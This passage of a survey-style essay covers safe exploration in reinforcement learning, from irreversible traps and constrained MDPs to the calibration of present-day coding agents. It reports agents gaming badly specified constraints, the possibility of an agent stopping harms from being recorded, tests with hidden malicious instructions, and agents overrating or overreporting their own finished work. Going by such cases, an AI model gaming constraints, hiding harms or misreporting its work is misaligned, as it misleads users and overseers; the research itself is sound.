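One remedy is to discount future rewards. Suppose the agent rules out any chance of success that would have produced its run of failures less than 5% of the time, and gives up once even the highest remaining chance makes trying worth less than a steady reward of 0.6. It then gives up after 17 failures with a discount factor of 0.9, about 200 with 0.99, and about 2,000 with 0.999. But discounting also makes the agent neglect the distant future. If the door has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening on each try, an agent that stops after 200 tries has only an 18% chance of seeing it open, and a designer who cares more about the distant future may regret that it stopped.

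A known time limit, like the one R-MAX plans with, also helps because it indicates how small a chance can be and still matter. But somebody has to supply the limit, and if it is too low, the agent may miss a real opportunity. Ignoring every state the agent has never visited is not enough either. In a second example from Ortner, the agent starts in the other state, and its first action takes it away for good. Because it has already visited that state, this rule doesn't tell it to ignore the state, and it may spend forever trying to return.

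Many guarantees, including the one for UCRL2, avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, in which case persistence is justified. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) shows how easily this assumption fails. In a standard taxi simulation, the list of states includes every combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of these 500 states can never occur in a run. An optimistic algorithm of the UCRL type kept trying to reach them, and its regret grew in proportion to time.

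Their algorithm, TUCRL, temporarily treats a move to an unvisited state as impossible once it has tried the action more than about √(t / SA) times without success, where t is the number of steps so far, S the number of states and A the number of actions. In a task with two states and two actions, this limit is 50 tries after 10,000 steps and 500 after a million. Because the limit keeps rising, the agent returns to the door from time to time, but it spends a shrinking share of its steps there, and its loss per step tends to zero.

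These rechecks add regret that no better design can remove entirely. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both find rare passages reasonably quickly when they exist and keep its regret to logarithmic growth when they don't. TUCRL also assumes that the agent can always return to its starting point from any state it can reach, so it can handle states that are unreachable but not moves that prevent it from returning.

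### When failure is permanent

In the 100-day problem, the new method has a 10% chance of working, and we have assumed that the agent can switch back the next morning if it fails. Suppose instead that a failed trial destroys the equipment, so the agent gets nothing for all 100 days. Trying the new method then has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 60 for the old one.

With T days left, a trial is worth pT, where p is the chance of success, and the old method is worth 0.6T. The trial pays only if p is above 60%, however long the agent has:

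| Days left | Chance of success needed if the agent can switch back | Chance needed if failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 13% | 60% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 60% |

A long future is no longer a reason to experiment, because the loss from a failure now grows in proportion to the length of that future, just as the gain from a success does.

The optimist still compares the best cases, 100 and 60, and tries the new method, which loses it 50 on average. Experience corrects its belief by the first evening, when it knows that the method has failed, but it can no longer use this knowledge. Under Hurwicz's rule, which mixes the best and worst cases, an agent would now have to give the best case a weight (α) above 0.6 to try the new method, compared with about 0.015 in the original problem.

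### Ergodicity

Researchers often exclude such cases by assuming ergodicity, which usually means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Ortner calls this weaker property "communicating" and reserves "ergodic" for tasks in which the agent eventually visits every state. Guarantees of low regret, like UCRL2's, need an assumption of this kind because an agent can't make up for a mistake it can't reverse.

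Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. Theorists can avoid assuming that traps are absent by having the task restart at regular intervals. A subtler way is to judge the agent only by what it could still achieve from its present position, as Sunehag and Hutter's error bounds do. By that standard, the optimist in the permanent version of the 100-day problem makes only one mistake, on the first morning. Every option yields 0 for the next 99 days, so none of its later choices counts as a mistake. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could achieve "subsequent optimality" by destroying itself.

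An agent that plays chess or learns in a simulator can safely assume ergodicity, meaning that it can always recover, because somebody can restart the game or the simulation. Elsewhere, the assumption can do much more damage than most simplifications if it is false. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare it with the assumption that random errors follow a normal distribution. An algorithm that wrongly assumes normal errors often does only slightly worse than expected, but one that wrongly assumes it can always recover may fail catastrophically.

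### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents with a very ambitious guarantee, called strong asymptotic optimality. In every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the value of such an agent's actions approaches the best it could still achieve, with probability 1. The theorem also assumes that the agent's actual environment has a property called No Heaven, which means that the agent never reaches a position where it can expect nearly the maximum reward from then on.

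Under these conditions, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it, witness it, or lose access to it. Losing access means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent with ordinary freedom to act in the world would normally have some way to destroy itself.

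To see why, suppose the agent has pressed a certain button 50 times without benefit and never presses it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give it the maximum reward forever after the 51st press. In that environment the agent would fall short permanently, so it wouldn't have the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of presses. An agent with the guarantee must therefore keep repeating every course of action forever, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. Like Ortner's agent, it can never rule out that the next attempt will succeed. But if one of these courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

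A weaker guarantee, which requires good performance only on average over time, leads to nearly the same result. The event either happens or stops being regularly available.

The theorem applies to any agent with the guarantee, whether or not it is an optimist. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had earlier introduced an agent, Inq, that becomes optimal in every computable environment. Inq explores whenever it expects to learn enough about which environment it is in, rather than out of optimism, and the theorem applies to it in full. An optimist with a short list of world-models may have none in which the 51st press brings paradise. If so, it stops pressing, which means that it lacks the guarantee but also escapes the destruction. The theorem also puts no limit on how long an agent's destruction may take, so it could come long after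 any period that the designers care about.

An agent that maximises expected value can decide that it has explored enough. In an example from the 2020 paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% chance that the date will never come and a 25% chance that it has already come, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again and never finds out whether it is missing a larger reward.

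One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be giving up something wonderful every day, but he thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tested it, whereas a strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

### No agent is safe everywhere

An optimist can reply that other agents face impossible choices too. In Marcus Hutter's example, one action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Whatever rule it follows, its probabilities of choosing the bad action in the two possible worlds add up to 1, so it can't be safe in both. Pessimism doesn't help, because an agent that refused every action that might lead to the minimum reward would have no actions left. Kosoy uses a similar pair of environments to show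 that every algorithm must have regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

This reply succeeds against anyone who demands safety in every possible environment. But many dangerous choices include an option that the agent knows is tolerable, such as the old method in the 100-day problem. An agent that keeps using the old method in that problem gets 60, while the optimist averages 10.

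In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has a safe option. In each round the agent sees a situation and either declines to act, for a reward of 0, or goes ahead, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the reward for going ahead is 1 minus the situation's distance from the nearest familiar situation. If that distance is 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time and so on, its average is infinite. An agent that always goes ahead in the first round therefore has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Algorithms that begin by trying every option have this problem.

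Liaw and Plaut also give a cautious algorithm whose average regret per round tends to zero if all situations come from one fixed distribution and similar situations have similar rewards. Caution is not enough when every situation is very unfamiliar, because an agent that always declines may miss a gain each time, and a single test could cause a loss larger than all those gains combined.

### Letting a mentor explore

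An agent doesn't have to take every risk itself if someone who already knows the dangers can show it what to do. Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected value. If its prior assigns some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy, and its planning horizon stays bounded, the probability of handing over control tends to zero and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

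Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three agents that explored for themselves, which kept going until they fell into traps. It handed over control on about 7% of steps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. It can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward, if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen. (Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which also has a mentor, addresses that risk by considering worst cases.)

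Kosoy's agent instead has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an advisor it can ask for help. It acts without advice only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. The advisor never enters a trap, so the agent doesn't either, unless it has wrongly discarded the true hypothesis. The agent's results approach the best possible even if the advisor is otherwise mediocre, as long as the advisor also has some small chance of taking the best action. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on its average loss per step falls to a tenth, while the number of times it needs advice rises about tenfold.

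An agent that asks a mentor for help can't always learn to act safely alone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either keep consulting its mentor at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The paper measures safety by the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period, a much stricter standard than a low average error. For example, an agent with a 0.1% risk of disaster per step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. An agent can become safe and independent only if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and actions that are safe in one situation are nearly as safe in similar ones.

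*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to the pursuit of reward, in tasks with infinitely many states, no restarts and mistakes that the agent can't undo. Over time, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does its rate of asking for help. But progress may be extremely slow. The paper's bound on the total shortfall over T time steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving the bound on the average shortfall therefore takes 16 times as long with one feature, and about four million times as long with ten.

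### Learning about disasters without causing them

People usually learn what is fatal from other people's accidents, small-scale experiments, and reasoning about how things work, rather than by trying it themselves. For example, we know that a nuclear war would be a disaster without having started one. Cohen and colleagues note that parents arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring might break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

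This works because the world is fairly regular. Physical laws are the same everywhere, small things often behave like large ones, and the effects of most actions stay local and fade. An optimist can also use this knowledge by ruling out the world-models it contradicts.

The knowledge has to be strong enough to remove a model from the agent's list of plausible models, though. Suppose an agent gives a 95% chance that some drastic action would ruin everything and a 5% chance that it would bring enormous benefits. An optimist that counts a 5% hypothesis as plausible takes the action at once. A Thompson sampler has a 64% chance of taking it within 20 draws if it learns nothing in the meantime. An expected-value agent takes it only if the benefits are large enough to outweigh the 95% chance of ruin.

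### How permanent failure changes the value of information

In the permanent version of the 100-day problem, knowing the truth in advance still raises the agent's expected total from 60 to 64, but trying is no longer a low-risk way to find out. A quick test that reveals the truth but might wreck the equipment is worthwhile only if the risk of wrecking it is below 6.25%, because 64 × 0.9375 = 60.

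Failure can also prevent the agent from learning anything more. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that map hazards such as mines and fires, where the most informative route may be the one most likely to destroy the robot. Suppose a route has eight stops, and at each one the robot has a 20% chance of being lost before it can make an observation there. It will make 3.3 observations on average. With a 1% risk per stop, it would make 7.6, so a safer route of the same length yields more information even if each observation is only half as useful. In the paper's simulations, planners that sought only information still gathered a great deal of it, but planners that also penalised risk could lose fewer robots.

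Sometimes an agent can learn by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that a firm can scale up but never scale back. Its effects become clearer with more use, but also with time. Going slowly delays the benefits but keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives. In the 100-day problem, suppose a report due in ten days will show whether the new method works. An agent that waits for the report can expect 0.1 × 96 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.6, which is much better than trying the method now and somewhat better than never trying it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on the speed of expansion that adjusts to new evidence gives the best worst-case result when a regulator doesn't know how a firm learns or exactly what the firm wants.

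More information can even make disaster more likely, as Kirk (2026) argues in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*. The result concerns games in which players abruptly change their actions once their shared belief crosses a threshold, and the change can cause permanent collapse. Suppose a bank's customers are 60% confident that it is sound and will all withdraw their money if their confidence drops below 50%. With no further news, the bank survives. A report that is right 80% of the time has a 44% chance of being unfavourable, which would cut their confidence to 27% and start a run, even though the bank might be sound. This is a danger for groups near such a threshold, but it gives a single agent no general reason to avoid learning, because an agent acting alone can read a report and still do what it would have done without it.

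### How often an agent could see a trap coming

Optimism about untried actions is much easier to defend if traps are rare, or if an agent can usually recognise them beforehand. Everyday experience suggests that most small experiments are harmless. But this evidence may be misleading, because a species that had fallen into a fatal trap would not have survived to report it, and a powerful new agent may do things that nobody has done before.

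A study could measure both points for a particular kind of work, such as maintaining databases. Before an agent took any action that was new to it, an assessor who didn't know the outcome would mark whether the action might cause permanent loss. The assessor would judge in advance because almost any trap looks obvious afterwards. The researchers would then carry out all the actions, marked or not, on copies of the system that they could restore.

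Suppose 10,000 new actions include ten traps, and the assessor marks nine of the traps and 5% of the harmless actions. About 9,500 actions remain unmarked, and one of them is a trap. If falling into it means losing 60, as in the 100-day problem, the average loss is about 0.006 per unmarked action, so trying these actions freely makes sense if their average gain is larger than that. If the assessor marked only two of the ten traps, the average loss would be about 0.05, or eight times as much.

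To be 95% confident that fewer than one unmarked action in 10,000 is a trap, the researchers would need to test about 30,000 in a row without finding one. Even that wouldn't prove the chance is zero, for the same reason that Ortner's agent can't prove its door will never open. Copies also reproduce only some kinds of harm. With a restored database, researchers can see what harm deleting a file would have done, but not what would have happened if the agent had sent the wrong instructions to a hospital. For traps like that, they would have to rely on records of past accidents and knowledge of how the system works.

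## Joining optimism about gains to caution about harm

An agent doesn't need one attitude to everything it is unsure of. A disappointing reward costs it little and teaches it something, while a serious harm may be permanent, so it has reason to be hopeful about rewards and wary of harms. If it estimates the two separately, it can follow a combined rule:

1. Rule out every action whose worst plausible harm exceeds a limit.
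2. Among the remaining actions, pick the one with the best plausible reward.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest this informally. Their agent would first rule out any action that leads to disaster in some world-model on its list, and then choose optimistically among the rest. Their error bounds would still hold, but only for the reduced task, from which the best action may be missing. (In the example with one heavenly and one hellish action, the rule forbids both.)

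### Three actions and a limit of 5%

Suppose the agent is not allowed to take any action that could have more than a 5% chance of causing harm. To compare the combined rule with pure optimism and pure pessimism, suppose also that causing harm is as bad as losing 10 units of reward.

| Action | Plausible reward | Plausible chance of harm | Worst total | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 1% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
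| B | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1 to 4% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0 to 20% | −1.5 | 1.0 |

A pure optimist takes C, which has the best total, and a pure pessimist takes A. The combined rule excludes C because its chance of harm could be 20%, then picks B over A because B's possible gain of 0.9 is higher than A's 0.5. If B turns out to yield only 0.3, the agent learns this by using it and switches to A. Each use of B carries at most a 4% risk of harm.

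A Hurwicz agent, which ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst cases, would also choose B if its weight α were between about 0.57 and 0.88. But if a harm were only as bad as losing 1 unit, the agent would not choose B at any α, because C would have a better best case and a better worst case. The combined rule requires a limit on harm, but not a judgment of how much gain would make up for it.

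Without a penalty for harm, the agent ignores any risk of harm below the limit. Suppose B really yields 0.6 and has a 4% chance of harm. With a penalty of 10 units, B's total is 0.2, which is less than A's worst total of 0.3. Without the penalty, the agent would keep choosing B, because 0.6 is more than A could possibly yield.

### How C could become available

The agent can't learn about C by trying it, so even if C is harmless and always yields 1.0, the agent will never use it unless data from other actions narrow its range. Suppose C does the same thing as A on a larger scale, and the agent knows that C is at most 20 times as likely as A to cause harm. After 1,200 uses of A without any harm, the agent can be 95% confident that A's chance of harm is below 0.25% and C's is therefore below 5%, so the rule permits C.

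But the rule gives the agent no reason to collect these data. The agent picks B as long as B might yield more than 0.5, so it may never use A. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. An agent that explores only for reward, and only among policies it already has grounds to call safe, may never reach the best policy. To reach it, the agent also has to widen the set of policies it has grounds to call safe, which can mean gathering data where it expects little reward.

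Widening the set takes time to produce a net gain. If B yields 0.8 per use and A yields 0.5, using A 1,200 times instead of B loses the agent 360. If C yields 1.0, the agent must use it 1,800 times in place of B to make up that loss. If C proves too dangerous to use, the agent never makes it up.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard way to state such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a cost that measures the harm of each action in each state, and a limit τ (tau) on the expected total cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that stay within the limit.

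The limit applies to an expected total, so it "does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories", as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. It is also a poor guide to the risk over a long series of runs, because small risks add up. To keep the risk of a disaster over 100 runs below 5%, designers would have to set the limit for each run at about 0.05%.

Averaging also allows actions that the simple rule forbids. A policy that picks C one time in 16 and B otherwise has a worst plausible harm of exactly 5%, so a constrained agent could try C occasionally. Anyone affected when it does may face a 20% risk. Designers who find this unacceptable can limit the risk at each step separately, but that may be too strict. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a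 moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

### Learning without exceeding the limit

Earlier optimistic algorithms for these problems kept regret growing only as the square root of the number of episodes, but their total violation of the limit could grow just as fast. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, asked whether an agent could learn as quickly without exceeding the limit at all. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy already known to be safe, whose expected cost, c⁰, is below τ. In each episode, the agent does the following:

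1. From its records, it estimates the rewards, the costs and the chances of moving between states, with a margin around each estimate, as in UCRL2.
2. It adds a multiple of the margin to each reward, which is the optimistic part, and another multiple to each cost, which is the pessimistic part.
3. It works out the safe policy's cost from these raised figures. If the result is at least halfway from c⁰ to τ, the agent knows too little, so it follows the safe policy for this episode.
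4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose raised cost is at most τ, and follows the one with the highest raised reward.

The usual argument for optimism requires the agent's chosen policy to look at least as good as the best policy really is. This can fail here because the pessimistic cost estimates may have excluded the best policy. Liu and colleagues therefore use a larger reward bonus. Once step 3 is satisfied, some mixture of the safe policy and the best policy always passes the cost test, and the larger bonus makes this mixture look at least as good as the best policy really is. The closer the safe policy's cost is to the limit, the larger the bonus has to be.

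With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, the agent never exceeds the limit in any episode. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, its regret grows roughly as

H³ / (τ − c⁰) × √(S³ × A × K).

Halving the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit doubles this figure. Like other worst-case bounds, this one is very large. With 20 states, two actions, ten steps and a gap of 1, the formula gives an average loss below 1 per episode only after about 16 billion episodes, even though it omits constants and logarithms.

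If the agent knows that a safe policy exists but not what it is, it can't avoid all violations. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, which estimates costs optimistically but aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks over time. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, though the constant can be very large. In this total, an episode well under the limit cancels out one that is over it, which makes sense for a fuel budget but not for injuries.

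### Why DOPE adds a second dose of optimism

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it performed very badly. The cost penalty is largest for unfamiliar actions, and the reward bonus isn't enough to offset it, so the agent avoids those actions and follows its safe policy for long stretches.

Their own algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), keeps both the bonus and the penalty but is also optimistic about where actions lead. OptPess-LP plans with a single estimate of the chances of moving between states, whereas DOPE considers every set of chances that fits the data and picks the most favourable one together with its policy. A policy passes the cost test if its penalised cost is within the limit for at least one of these sets. The penalty is large enough to cover the difference between the favourable model and the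 true one, so the chosen policy is still safe with high probability. The added optimism lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S, which is 10 for a task with 100 states.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on small simulated tasks, averaging over 20 runs. In one task, a wireless station sends media to a device that can store up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet 90% of the time, or a slow one, which delivers one 10% of the time. It tries to keep the device from running out of packets, but may use the fast service on only half the steps on average. An algorithm with optimism and no pessimism had the lowest regret but clearly exceeded the limit on fast service. DOPE and OptPess-LP both stayed within it. DOPE's regret began to level off after an initial period on the safe policy, while OptPess-LP's was still rising at a constant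 rate. Starting with a bolder safe policy lowered DOPE's regret slightly.

### Larger tasks and unknown limits

DOPE has to list every state, so its computing time grows with the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues avoid this in tasks where a limited number of known features determine rewards, costs and movements between states. Their agent computes policies that weigh safety against optimistic reward, and searches for the smallest weight on safety that satisfies the pessimistic cost test. If even the largest weight fails, the agent uses its safe policy, which it needs less and less often. The agent stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, its regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, and its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. However, the method handles only one limit, and every episode has to start in the same state.

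In some tasks even the limit is uncertain. A self-driving car may enter a country with different traffic laws, and nobody knows the safe dose of a new drug in advance. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) let the agent estimate its limits from noisy observations, using only recent ones in case conditions change. The agent can then act on the strictest plausible limit, the loosest, or a blend. With either extreme, the bounds on regret and total violation both grow as the square root of the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero, but the agent may exceed its limits many times while learning, even when it assumes the strictest ones. The agent also needs observations of the limit, which a car can get from speed signs but a drug trial may get only by harming someone.

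Wendl and colleagues tested the approach outside simulation, on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a goal. In their algorithm, SOOPER, the agent adds the cost it has incurred so far to the worst plausible cost of taking its next action and then following a safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, the agent follows the safe policy instead. A bonus for uncertainty leads the agent to explore and to widen the range of what it can safely do. The car started with a cautious policy trained in a simulator. On average over five runs, it roughly doubled its reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout training.

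### What has to be true for this to work

Someone has to say what counts as harm and measure it. According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), agents can game badly specified constraints. If a constraint covers only collisions, for example, a car can force other drivers off the road without violating it. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimist with a mentor, the combined rule can't avoid harms that nobody has specified.

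Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, reduce the difficulty somewhat by having designers supply data about harm instead of a definition. To judge an action, the system multiplies its credence in each theory by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Suppose it has credences of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 in three theories that predict harm with chances of 1%, 50% and 100%. The products are 0.009, 0.04 and 0.02, so the system treats the risk as 50%, although the average prediction, weighted by credence, is only about 7%. If the system gave the true theory some credence at the start and the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the true risk will eventually be no higher than the system's estimate. An agent might still find a way to stop a harm from being recorded, and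 Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open.

The agent also needs a safe policy to start from. *DOPE* calls this necessary if the agent must never exceed its limit on harm, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the theory to agents with several goals, also starts by running a safe policy. Standard deep reinforcement learning starts with a random policy, as *SHAPO* (2026) notes, and so causes harm while it learns. A hospital can start from its current treatments and a factory from its current settings, but for a new kind of work there may be no safe policy to copy.

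Finally, the ranges must contain the true values. If the agent wrongly put C's chance of harm at 0 to 4%, the combined rule would choose C, because its best plausible reward is the highest. If each upper limit on harm has a 5% chance of being too low, about five of 100 attractive but dangerous actions will look safe, and an optimistic agent will favor those five. Theorists can widen the ranges until they all hold simultaneously. This is harder with neural networks. SOOPER, for example, estimates its uncertainty from how much several networks disagree, so it misses any mistake they share.

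In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) address this selection error by limiting how much more often a new policy may take any action than a safe policy does. If the maximum ratio is 5, the new policy can take an action at most 10% of the time when the safe policy takes it 2% of the time. They start with a low ratio and raise it step by step, stopping before the estimated risk, with an allowance for error, exceeds the user's limit. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved the results because the system tried fewer designs that couldn't work. But this method can't open up an option like C either, because an action that the safe policy never takes stays forbidden at any ratio.

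### Agents that use language and tools

An agent that sends emails and edits files can do harm in more ways than anyone can list, and steps that look harmless separately can be harmful together. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Checking each step in isolation may miss the leak.

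An agent can also stay within a limit on the rate of harmful steps while doing harm in every task. If each task takes 25 steps and one of them is harmful, the rate is 4%, which is within a 5% limit. Yu and colleagues therefore limit the share of tasks in which any harm occurs. A program gives each proposed action a risk score, and a person or an isolated test environment takes over when the score passes a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using past records. With 492 recorded tasks and a 5% limit, they choose the highest threshold that would have let harm through in no more than 23 tasks.

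They tested this on records from two small language models facing hidden malicious instructions, and counted five kinds of harm, such as leaks of private data and financial actions. Limiting harm per task kept the average share of tasks with harm within the limit, but under strict limits the safeguard stopped almost every task. When they limited the rate of harmful steps instead, the share of tasks with harm was often as high as with no safeguard, at 13% to 23%. The guarantee holds only if future tasks resemble the recorded ones, and it covers only the listed harms.

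Other recent designs come closer to the combined rule. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a language-model agent tries to complete its task within a risk budget, and the system rejects any step that would exceed the remaining budget and looks for an alternative. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that answer questions about images under one limit on harmful answers and another on needless refusals, so that caution doesn't make them useless. Both limits apply to rates measured by an automatic scorer, so if the scorer misses half of the harmful answers, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%.

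So the combined rule can guide such agents where designers can list the main harms, detect them and start the agent with a safe policy, such as reading files and drafting messages without sending them. An experiment could show how well the rule works beyond these conditions. Researchers would give copies of one agent the same office tasks on systems they can restore, with the same starting policy and list of harms. One copy would follow the combined rule, one would be optimistic about everything and one would be pessimistic about everything. The researchers should record forbidden side effects separately from task success, as *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test for tool-using agents, does.

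The researchers should also plant some hazards that are not on the agents' list. Assessors who don't know which rule each agent followed should then look for harm of any kind. The combined rule would be worth using if its agent completed more tasks than the pessimist while keeping listed harms within the limit. If it also caused many more unlisted harms than the pessimist, its optimism would be leading it into dangers that its caution doesn't cover. Telling a true harm rate of 4% from one of 5% would take well over 1,000 tasks. Halfway through, the researchers should change the type of task without warning, to see whether the agent's ranges for harm widen before it acts on them.

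## How optimistic present-day AI agents are, and what follows from it

Most AI agents in use today are language models that can run programs, search the web and edit files. Developers rarely give them an explicit optimistic rule like UCB1's, so researchers must judge an agent's optimism from what it predicts, tries and assumes. An agent can be far too optimistic in one of these respects and too cautious in another.

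### Mistakes that agents don't notice

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 series of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked every submission, but the agents never saw the results. The agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but when they had to build on their own earlier work, the final code passed every test in only 51% of the series.

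Part of the drop is arithmetic. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time will get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time. If it reports every request as done, it is slightly overconfident about each one but badly overconfident about the series. One mistake also makes the next more likely. Requests failed about twice as often when the code they built on was already broken. Some of those requests were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the original developers' code.

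The agents usually said a request was done when their own tests passed, although these tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An agent that misreads a request will probably write a test with the same misreading. These agents didn't see their failures, so the usual defence of optimism, that failure corrects it, doesn't apply to them.

Reviewing the code didn't help much either. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the answers were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were more pessimistic about all the code, rejecting between 41% and 58% of the correct code, and were hardly better at telling correct code from wrong code.

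Telling agents that their work had failed a check did help, even without further details. It raised the share of new faults that agents repaired at the next step from 8–30%, depending on the model, to 28–60%. The share of completed series rose from 51% to 59%, although agents also broke more things that had previously worked. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without details. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two percentage points. A user who tries out the program after each request can therefore report that something looks wrong without being sure of it.

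### What agents predict about their own work

Agents' optimism about their own work varies by model. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes preliminary studies in which agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and sometimes gave a score in the mid-90s to work that deserved less than 50. But Claude Opus 5, which came out at about the same time as GPT-5.6 Sol, usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

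Agents' optimism also varies with what they are forecasting. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's main experiment, agents predicted how long 222 tasks would take them. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the time for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 for 63%. People usually underestimate how long their tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A model that overrates its work can therefore still be pessimistic about its speed, so it is too broad to call the model "optimistic".

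The best-known figures on forecasts of success come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three models each attempted 100 tasks, picked at random from a benchmark that requires substantial changes to real software. A second copy of the same model, which could read the changed code but not run it, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

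| Model | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If a user gains 1 from each success and loses 1 from each failure, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts imply an average gain of 0.46 per task, but the user would actually lose an average of 0.30.

Developers have since replaced all three models, so these numbers don't describe current agents. But Cuadron and Gupta's reviewing test suggests the underlying weakness remains.

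The models do much better on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was about as accurate as a human tester's, with an average squared error of 0.103 against 0.105. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5, which allows a rough comparison. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, was 0.14 on the questions and 0.37 on the software tasks. Developers can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on questions will also be well calibrated on projects.

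### Asking a reviewer to look for faults

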